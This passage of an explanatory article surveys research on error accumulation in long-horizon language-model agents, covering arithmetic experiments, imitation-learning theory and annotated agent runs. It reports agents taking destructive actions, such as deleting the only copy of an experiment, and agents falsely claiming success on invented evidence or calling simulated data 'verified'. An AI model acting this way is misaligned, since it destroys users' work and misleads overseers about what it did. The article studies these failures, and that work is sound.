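| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
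| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | first 48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did equally well on the first six steps of 24-step and 48-step tasks. The difference appeared mostly at steps 19 to 24, where 1.8% of the runs that were still correct went wrong in the 24-step task, compared with 13.4% in the 48-step task. On a fresh set of problems, the figure for the 24-step task was 5.4%, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

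A longer problem puts longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more results. Zhao separated these effects by giving the model long lists but instructing it to output only the first 24 values. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for a loss of 11.5 points. Asking for more steps accounted for a loss of 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the extra instruction seems to have helped slightly, by 3.3 points, leaving a total loss of 9.5. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less than the lengths at which researchers usually study the effects of a long context. They also made the model's output 42% longer, so the cause could be either the difficulty of finding the right entry in a longer list or the longer reasoning.

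For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for a drop of 16.9 points, about half of the total, and asking for more steps accounted for 11.4. Some of that 11.4-point drop came from runs that gave no readable answer, but leaving those runs out still gives a drop of 8.2 points.

The effect also occurs when steps don't depend on each other. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the same calculations as separate expressions, with each starting number written out, and accuracy on the first 24 still fell by 3.6 percentage points when there were 48 expressions. It is unclear whether the loss is greater for dependent steps, because the answer depends on the measure used. The chain lost more percentage points, but the odds of a correct answer fell by a larger factor for the separate expressions, which started with almost no errors.

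The experiments also show that, for this kind of arithmetic, the hazard rose during the task on at least some of the problems. If the hazard on a problem doesn't rise, the chance of getting 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was on average 49.5 percentage points below that minimum. For gpt-oss-20b, with 96 and 48 steps, the shortfall was 13.2 points. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't rely on the prefix assumption.

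Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The failure rate in each block of six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in a task of only 24 steps. A fresh start removes both the longer lists and the model's own earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Someone must also verify the midpoint result before restarting, because a wrong one would carry the error into the new task.

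When Zhao estimated the shape from final outcomes alone, as one would have to with METR's data, the estimates were too high. In the replication with recommended settings, final outcomes gave a shape of 7.45, while a comparison within the runs gave 4.20. The estimate from final outcomes was higher in all five comparisons on Qwen3-8B. In 240 simulated experiments where the prefix assumption was true, a gap this clear appeared only once. Zhao doesn't rely on the size of the gap, because the method's estimates often hit the upper limit set for the shape.

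These results don't transfer directly to agents. Both models are small, and they worked through arithmetic in a single response, without tools or feedback. The experiments also measure problem length in requested steps, and nobody knows how that relates to the human time METR uses to measure tasks. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail even when the early steps are identical, but not how badly it fails in software engineering.

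### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao also applied the method of paired runs to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and have 155 in common. The analysis focuses on models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, five in the older release and ten in the newer one.

The calculation rests on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, hidden difficulty must vary in the same way at every task length, and METR's decisions about which runs to repeat or exclude must not depend on those runs' outcomes. The average success rate must also follow a logistic curve. The result can be called a hazard within a task only if the prefix assumption holds.

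None of the main analyses found a falling hazard for any model, but this doesn't rule one out. For the leading models, most estimates pointed to a rising hazard, though the strength of this result depends on which runs and tasks are included.

| Runs and tasks included | Leading models with a clearly rising hazard, older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
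| Only pairs from separate batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timed conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with an expert's estimate of human time | none could be tested | 0 of 6 |

The result holds up fairly well when the analysis uses pairs from separate batches, which guard against faults that affect several runs at once. But in the newer release, the result disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times. Random errors in the estimated times probably don't explain this, because Zhao shows that such errors either leave the calculation unchanged or make a rising hazard harder to find. Removing the estimates should therefore not have weakened the result.

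More plausibly, tasks with measured times differ in difficulty from tasks with estimated times, and combining them distorts the curves. Across all the models Zhao could analyse, the median shape was about 1.3 for tasks with measured times and 1.0 for those with estimated times, but 1.5 for the two together. These medians come from slightly different sets of models. Zhao suggests this kind of mixing of tasks as a possible cause but does not establish it.

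An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao cites, independently reached a similar conclusion from METR's data, finding shapes above 1 after correcting for hidden difficulty. This result also depends on the prefix assumption. If long tasks are harder from the start, an estimate above 1 may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time people need. Zhao's arithmetic experiments found that the assumption was violated in this direction. METR's data therefore provide only weak evidence that the risk of failure rises during a task, and no good reason to believe that it falls.

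Collecting better data would not be very expensive for a benchmark that already repeats its runs. Its designers would have to build tasks of different lengths that share their first steps, and record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint chosen in advance. They wouldn't need to run the same problem at both lengths. Zhao repeatedly split an experiment's 100 problems into random halves, using only the short versions of one half and only the long versions of the other. The violation was still detectable in all 200 splits of the replication data, and in 76% of the splits from the experiment that looked for the cause.

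## Why can one mistake make the next more likely?

In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, the risk of error rose during a task. Earlier mistakes can't explain that rise, because the hazard is calculated only from runs with no mistake so far. How a first mistake affects later steps is a separate question, which robotics researchers studied as a problem in imitation learning well before language-model agents existed.

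In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose a person drives a racing kart round a track and a program learns to copy the steering. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a kart at the edge. When the program steers slightly wrong and the kart drifts to the edge, the program is in a situation that was rare in its training data, so it is more likely to steer wrong again. This mismatch between the situations in training and the situations in use is called distribution shift.

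Language models start out as imitators too. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. When it later writes by itself, it predicts each token from the text it has already written.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a learner imitates an expert, its errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task has T steps, and the learner has a chance ε of making a mistake at any step where it is in a situation the expert would also have reached. Suppose also, as the worst case, that the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake.

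The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. A first mistake at step t spoils that step and the T − t steps after it, which makes T − t + 1 wrong steps. Adding up all the possible positions of the first mistake gives

expected wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 50.5 wrong steps. The exact expected number is lower, about 37, because the bound uses a 1% chance of a first mistake at step 80, although more than half of the runs have already gone wrong by then. If the learner instead corrected every mistake immediately, it would average one wrong step in 100.

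The table also includes the earlier example of an agent with a 20% chance of getting back on track at each step.

| Steps in the task | Bound | No way back | 20% chance of recovery per step | Immediate repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 37 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 200 | 201 | 114 | 9.3 | 2 |

If a learner can't recover from a mistake, doubling the length of a short task nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. This growth slows on long tasks because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the total. Even a modest chance of recovery reduces the growth, so that doubling the task's length only about doubles the number of wrong steps.

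The published bound is T²ε, which is 100 in this example, so it allows every step to be wrong. It is looser because it fixes only the average error rate over the run. A learner that averages 1% over 100 steps could always get the first step wrong and make no errors in the expert's later situations. If it never returned to those situations after its first mistake, it would get all 100 steps wrong. The bound therefore can't be tightened without further assumptions, but it describes the worst case, and most learners do better.

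### DAgger

A year later, the same researchers and a colleague proposed what is still the standard remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the program records every situation it gets into.
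3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the researchers keep the version that does best in a validation test.

In early rounds, the expert can take control some of the time so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

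Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, Super Tux Kart. A learner that only copied a human driver kept falling off the track, and more recordings didn't help because the good laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, each about one lap long, the learner never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get away from one. Learners trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the expert then labeled the correct action for that situation.

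The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The learner's earlier guesses supplied only a small part of its input (its guess at the previous letter), while the image of the current letter was always correct.

DAgger restores linear growth because it measures and reduces the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. A run in which the learner acts for the first 30 steps and the expert handles the rest differs by one decision from a run in which the learner acts for the first 31. That decision adds loss only if the learner gets it wrong, which happens with probability ε. A mistake adds at most u when the expert handles every later step. Going from a run that is all expert to one that is all learner takes T such changes, so the total extra loss is at most uTε.

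The number u reflects how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. If getting back on track takes five steps on average, u is about 5, and the bound for 100 steps at a 1% error rate is 5 wrong steps, close to the 4.6 in the table. If a mistake can never be undone, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. DAgger therefore helps only where an expert could still recover from the mistake.

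There are two other drawbacks. The ε in this result is the error rate in situations the learner creates for itself. These may be harder than the expert's, so ε can be higher than 1%. Someone also has to label all those situations in every round.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Whether learning from recordings alone scales badly depends on what one holds fixed, as Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). For years the earlier results had seemed to show that it was bound to scale badly. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of recorded demonstrations. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per step may fall as the task gets longer.

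Their proof for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation uses the fact that the learner's and the expert's runs are identical until the learner first disagrees with the expert. The chance that they disagree anywhere in a run is therefore the same whether one follows the learner or the expert, and it can be estimated from the expert's recordings alone. However badly the learner does after a disagreement, it can lose at most R, the total reward for the task.

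What remains is to make disagreement rare. Foster and colleagues analyse learners that train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner according to how low a probability it gave to each of the expert's actions. Language models train with the same loss in their first stage. With n demonstrations, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

where M is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear. For a million candidates and δ of 5%, 1,400 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss below 10% of the total reward, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

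The guarantee needs several conditions.

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, longer tasks would need more demonstrations.
- The total reward must not grow with the task. This is true of a job that either succeeds or fails. If every step earns its own reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to length.
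- If the expert's choices are partly random, the shortfall can shrink more slowly, with the square root of n.

Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking figure and on the video game Beamrider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. The imitators fell no further behind their experts on long runs than on short ones. But a small language model that had to close nested brackets in the right order got worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, which required a more complex expert for longer sequences.

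For language models, the hardest condition to accept is that some candidate matches the expert, because no model reproduces human writing exactly. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped this condition and compared the trained model with the best model in its class. They found that the trained model's error can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows with the length of the text. A more robust version of the training keeps this factor roughly proportional to length, and no next-token objective can do better in general. Other methods could in principle avoid the growth altogether, but Rohatgi and Block show a trade-off between the data and the computation these methods need.

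### When errors grow exponentially

All these results count a step as either right or wrong, which suits a choice among buttons or tokens but not a choice of steering angle. A learner that copies steering angles almost never matches one exactly, so its error rate is nearly 100% however close it comes.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small inaccuracies of this kind can grow exponentially, even in a system that settles down after any disturbance, both when left alone and under the expert's control. For any method that produces a smooth, simple policy from recordings, there is a case in which the error in use is larger than the error in training by a factor that grows by at least 5% per step, up to a ceiling. Growth of 5% per step multiplies an error by about 130 over 100 steps and by about 17,000 over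 200.

The reason is that the recordings don't show how the system responds to every action. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. The expert's corrections for one would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Any simple policy the learner adopts will turn each small deviation into a larger one in one of the two systems.

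This is again a worst case. The simulated walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its imitators showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues found several ways to avoid it. A learner can commit to several actions at a time, as many robots now do, or use a policy with more complex randomness. It also helps if the expert's recordings are varied enough to cover situations near the usual path. But if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

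| Result | Growth of the loss with task length T | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | up to T² | fixed error rate in the expert's situations, no recovery |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | T | fixed error rate in the learner's own situations, limited cost per mistake |
| Foster and colleagues | none | fixed number of demonstrations, an exact match among the candidates, shared parameters, capped total reward |
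| Rohatgi and Block | at least T, relative to the best available model | next-token training, no exact match among the candidates |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | exponential, up to a ceiling | continuous actions, simple policy, unknown system |

An agent that writes text and calls tools chooses among a finite set of tokens, so the exponential result doesn't apply to it directly. The other four results differ mainly in whether mistakes can be repaired and how well the training covers the situations that mistakes create, and both have to be measured for language models.

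### A running total with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues, whose horizon formula appeared earlier, also ran the best-known experiment on this question. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one word and must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

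Sinha and colleagues score each turn by whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the correct total is 57 but the model reports 60. If the next number is 10 and the model reports 70, that turn counts as correct. One mistake doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong, so a decline in accuracy per turn needs another explanation.

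The main tests used seven models with downloadable weights, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Instead, accuracy per turn fell steadily as the task went on.

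The models could look up numbers almost perfectly over many turns, and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly. But their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

The decline could be due to the context getting longer with every turn. To separate this from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They varied that share while keeping the conversation the same length, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

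Even with a perfectly correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model errs more when its own earlier errors are in its context.

This is much stronger evidence than a raw comparison like the one for SWE-agent's edits. The researchers chose where to plant the errors, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain the difference.

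Larger model size largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the planted errors increased.

Distribution shift alone doesn't explain this well, because a larger model, trained on more text, should be less affected by an unfamiliar context. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is related to in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in their input. A model trained to predict likely text should continue a series of correct sums with another correct sum. But it may continue a series full of mistakes with another mistake, because in human writing, a page with many errors probably contains more of them further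 down. A model that did this would be imitating human writing accurately, so getting better at imitation wouldn't fix the problem.

### Reasoning before the answer

The result changed when Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, in which the model writes a long private chain of reasoning before each answer. Developers train this mode partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct results. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

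Ordinary Gemma3 models that were asked to reason step by step still did worse as the errors in their history increased. This result is harder to interpret, though, because the researchers also had to invent flawed reasoning to go with the flawed answers.

The thinking models may have succeeded for at least two reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Or it may have helped that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves less of the past in the context. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and saw that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. If so, the models must have recalculated the total from the original words, which an agent often can't do. An agent that has edited 30 files can't ignore its edits and start from the task description, because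 the files have changed.

Reasoning first also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested could add more than six numbers in one turn with 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, both far below the figure given earlier for GPT-5. These are all 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to current limits.

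Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents. They reviewed published annotations of failed runs and judged that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need web research and other tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because they are based on agents repeating their mistakes, which may also happen when a task is too hard for the agent.

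### Later tests of reasoning models

Work from 2026 confirms that errors in the context harm performance, but it casts doubt on the idea that reasoning solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two incorrect solutions attached and told them to check each solution before writing their own. For comparison, they also tested the models on the same problems without the incorrect solutions. The table gives results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

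| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

Across the tasks, most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points or more. The strongest models lost much less, and sometimes nothing. Telling a model that the draft was wrong didn't restore its performance on most of the tests.

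The drafts also influenced the form of the new answers. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, so each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. After seeing a wrong draft, models produced trees that were more like the draft's than the trees they produced without one. They were reusing parts of the draft's method, even though they had to replace its answer.

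Both studies included Qwen3-32B, but its thinking mode resisted errors only in the running-total task. This is probably because it could ignore its old answers in that task, whereas Cheng and colleagues made it read an attempt at the problem it was solving. An agent revising its own failed patch also has to read an earlier attempt. However, most of the drafts in Cheng and colleagues' study came from other models, so it isn't a direct replication of self-conditioning.

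Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found a similar effect in conversations. When the chat already contained a wrong answer to the same question, either suggested by the user or given earlier by the model, performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning and 40% on coding across a group of models that included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In tests on smaller models, it fell by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated wrong replies rose from one to five. The planted answers in the multiple-choice tests were random wrong options, so a mistake can mislead a model even if the model would not have made it itself.

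A wrong step often does not lead to a wrong answer, though. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning to make it wrong, and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 26.9% of the continuations, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3%, and ended with a wrong answer in 27.8%. A simpler classification method based on fixed rules put the share of wrong answers at 43.0%. LeCun's assumption that text can never return to a correct path is therefore false for most of these errors.

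### What changes when models learn from their own runs

Most theory about imitation learning concerns a learner that trains on someone else's decisions. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train agents on the agents' own runs. The agent attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the decisions in successful runs more likely. During these runs, the agent's context includes its own mistakes, so it can learn what to do after making them.

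The central idea of DAgger is that a learner gets better at recovering from mistakes if its training contains the situations that its own mistakes lead to. This idea also applies to language models. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested an easier substitute. They inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance on simple tasks hardly improved. Even when a model detected its error, it often repeated it in the correction. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the artificial errors and the models' real errors, which is another case of distribution shift.

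Nam and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because planted errors helped in their training. Ordinary reinforcement learning left models vulnerable to wrong answers in the chat, while reinforcement learning with planted wrong answers improved performance in such chats by 43 to 60% compared with the ordinary kind. But Wu and colleagues showed the model a correction to imitate, whereas Nam and colleagues only gave it a conversation containing errors and rewarded it if it found a correct answer by itself. Their result also shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't solve the problem. A model that practises only on fresh questions never encounters a conversation that has already gone wrong, so it can't learn to recover from one.

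The same limit applies to the length of runs. An agent that has practised on hour-long tasks will encounter unfamiliar situations in a week-long task, and the theory does not guarantee that its skill at recovering from mistakes will carry over to them.

The mathematical guarantees for imitation learning don't carry over to reinforcement learning. In DAgger, an expert labels every situation with the right action, so a run of 100 steps yields 100 corrections. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the same run yields only one result, success or failure, and the algorithm must use many runs to estimate which steps were responsible. The linear bound assumes that the learner has already reached a low error rate in the situations it encounters, which reinforcement learning may or may not achieve. The result by Foster and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it concerns learning from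 an expert's demonstrations. However, an agent trained on results isn't limited to copying, so this training doesn't push it to reproduce the mistakes that tend to follow other mistakes in human text.

The harm done by a mistake, u, still matters under any training method, because it depends partly on the environment. For example, an agent can learn to restore a deleted file if a backup exists, but without one, training can only make the deletion less likely.

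## What happens after the first mistake in real agent runs?

Experiments with planted errors show that one wrong step can cause another, but these experiments use short, artificial tasks. To learn how mistakes affect real work, researchers have to read recorded runs and mark where each run went wrong.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,518 runs in three kinds of work. In software engineering (565 runs), the agents fixed reported problems in real code repositories. In computer use (1,851 runs), they completed tasks by typing commands in a terminal. In science (102 runs), they analysed biological data. "Terminal tasks" is a clearer name than "computer use", which often refers to agents that click through graphical programs. The researchers also released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark, TRAVERSE, and used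 labelled runs to train a model called Scout to find mistakes.

### Labelling the steps

A step counts as wrong in this study only if it meets three conditions. It must change something or commit the agent to a decision, so just reading a file can't be a mistake. It must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. And it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task, although a later step may make up for it.

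Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. For coding and terminal tasks, the labels on the other steps came from existing datasets, which the researchers checked and standardised. The science runs have a label only for the first mistake.

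### How often agents recover

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of these runs they never acknowledged the mistake in their later reasoning, according to a language model that read the runs. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

| Outcome | No wrong step | At least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 804 | 343 |
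| Failed | 588 | 783 |

The annotators found no wrong step in 588 of the failed runs (43%). Rahman and colleagues describe these as diffuse failures, which build up over several weak decisions. An account of failure that starts from a first mistake therefore applies only to the other 57%.

Recovery rates also differed widely by type of task. After a mistake, agents still solved 72% of coding tasks but only 19% of terminal tasks. The average recovery rate is closer to the terminal figure because about three quarters of the runs with a mistake were terminal tasks.

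Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When a coding agent breaks something, a failing test or an error message often points to the problem, and a passing test confirms the fix. The agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of the coding runs, but the tests made up for that. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check whether they had fixed it.

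A recovery rate is easier to interpret next to the success rate of runs without a mistake. The published figures imply that agents solved roughly three quarters of the coding runs in which annotators found no wrong step, barely more than the 72% they solved after a mistake. In terminal tasks, they solved about 50% of runs without a mistake and 19% of runs with one. So mistakes went with a much lower success rate only in terminal tasks, as the feedback explanation predicts. But nobody has tested that explanation, for example by taking the tests away from coding agents, and the terminal tasks were harder to begin with.

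Noticing a mistake seemed to make little difference to recovery. Coding agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed, and terminal agents recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. Combining the domains makes noticing look harmful, because most of the agents that noticed were working on terminal tasks, where recovery is rare. Noticing could still help, since agents mostly notice a mistake after an error message, and mistakes that produce error messages may be harder to repair.

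### Wrong steps come in short bursts

The labels also show that a step was much more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. In coding, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues report stickiness ratios (the error rate after a wrong step divided by the rate after a correct one) of 13.7 for coding and 10.9 for terminal tasks.

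The simplest model of such a sequence has two states, correct and wrong, and the chance that the next step is wrong depends only on the current step's state. In this model, a burst of wrong steps in coding has a 59.6% chance of ending after each step, so it lasts an average of 1/0.596, or about 1.7, steps.

The share of wrong steps, w, follows from the fact that bursts must begin about as often as they end. A burst begins when a wrong step follows a correct one and ends when a correct step follows a wrong one, so for coding

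(1 − w) × 0.030 = w × 0.596

which gives w = 4.8%.

| | Coding | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average length of a burst | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Share of wrong steps according to the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps in the data | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The last two rows agree well, but this is little evidence that the chain is a good model, because bursts begin about as often as they end in any long sequence, whatever causes them.

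Terminal runs with at least one wrong step contained 7.5 wrong steps on average, in about three separate bursts. Between bursts, the agents took steps that the annotators considered correct, yet they failed 81% of these tasks, so an unbroken streak of errors can't be the main reason for failure. The lasting harm more likely comes from the state that a mistake leaves behind, such as a damaged file or a false belief in the agent's context. The annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time, so an agent that has installed the wrong version of a program can spend the rest of the run taking steps that are labeled correct.

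Some of this harm doesn't affect the result of the task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. A language model audited all the runs and found 65 unsafe actions. Three quarters of them were irreversible, and 54% of the 65 had been labeled as correct steps. The count depends heavily on which model is the judge, though. One model found 3 solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action, and another found 14.

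### Why the stickiness ratio isn't a causal effect

Rahman and colleagues interpret the ratio as the factor by which one wrong step raises the chance that the next is wrong. But wrong steps would also cluster if some tasks were much harder than others. Such hidden differences in difficulty can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each. Each step has a 1% chance of being wrong in 90 of the tasks and a 60% chance in the other 10, and no step affects any other. The easy tasks produce 90 wrong steps and the hard tasks produce 600, so most wrong steps occur in hard tasks, where the next step is likely to be wrong too. Across all tasks, a step is wrong 52% of the time after a wrong step and 3.5% of the time after a correct one. The stickiness ratio is about 15, higher than either measured ratio, even though no mistake caused another.

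The real runs show signs of such mixing. If the chain described every terminal run equally well, 26% of 25-step runs (about the median length) would contain no wrong step, but 55% of the terminal runs had none. The wrong steps are therefore concentrated in fewer runs than the chain predicts, either because those tasks were harder or because weaker agents attempted them.

Earlier errors probably still cause some of the clustering, since planted errors make later errors more likely. But we can't use the ratio to estimate how many wrong steps an agent would avoid if it avoided the first one.

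### How long a mistake can be repaired

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the time between a mistake and its consequences. The study covered 1,794 runs with seven models and three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, which also supplied the terminal tasks above. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels.

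In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the annotators marked three points:

- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure and isn't necessarily the first error in the run
- the point after which the agent never got back on track
- the first visible sign that something was wrong

The median failed run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. The agent typically had only one step to recover, and in 39% of the runs it had none. Visible signs of trouble appeared at a median of step 16, by which time most of the runs were already beyond recovery.

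In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent continued as if it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong directory. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. Everything it did in between would have been reasonable in the right directory.

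"Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent didn't recover, and the annotators knew how each run had ended. An agent that checked its location at step 10 could still have moved the pages.

After the point of no return, 82% of the failed runs continued for some time without making progress. The most wasteful pattern was repairing the wrong problem, which was the main activity in 24% of the failed runs but accounted for 39% of the wasted steps. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence, usually only after the run could no longer succeed.

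Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which contained at least one. In Rahman and colleagues' study of terminal tasks, only 23% of solved runs contained a wrong step. The two studies share five models, so the gap probably comes mostly from their definitions. Zhao, Li and colleagues count any problematic step as an error, while Rahman and colleagues leave out small slips that the agent corrects in passing. This difference affects the number of recoveries more than the recovery rate. If every failed run contained an error, Rahman and colleagues' agents recovered in about 27% of the runs that had errors, close to the 19% that Zhao, Li and colleagues found.

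In the second study, signs of trouble appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such signs, agents acted on at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of the failed runs. Part of this gap comes from the method, because only the time before that point counts in a failed run, and the first sign often came later. The comparison is consistent with acting on a warning rescuing a run, but it probably exaggerates the effect.

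Rahman and colleagues measure hidden failure by counting failed runs whose last step looks correct, which they call silent. These made up 84.1% of the failed coding and terminal runs, including every failed run in which no step was wrong. Excluding those lowers the figure to roughly 70%. Most steps in the failed runs are correct anyway, so an agent that stopped at a random point would also usually end on a correct one. The measure does show that checking an agent's last step is a poor way to tell whether it succeeded.

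### Evidence that agents don't use

Wang and colleagues, whose study opens with the renamed chat account, asked whether a failing agent could have known it was making a mistake. They studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web research, and traced each failure to the earliest fault that affected the final result.

The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of those 68 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

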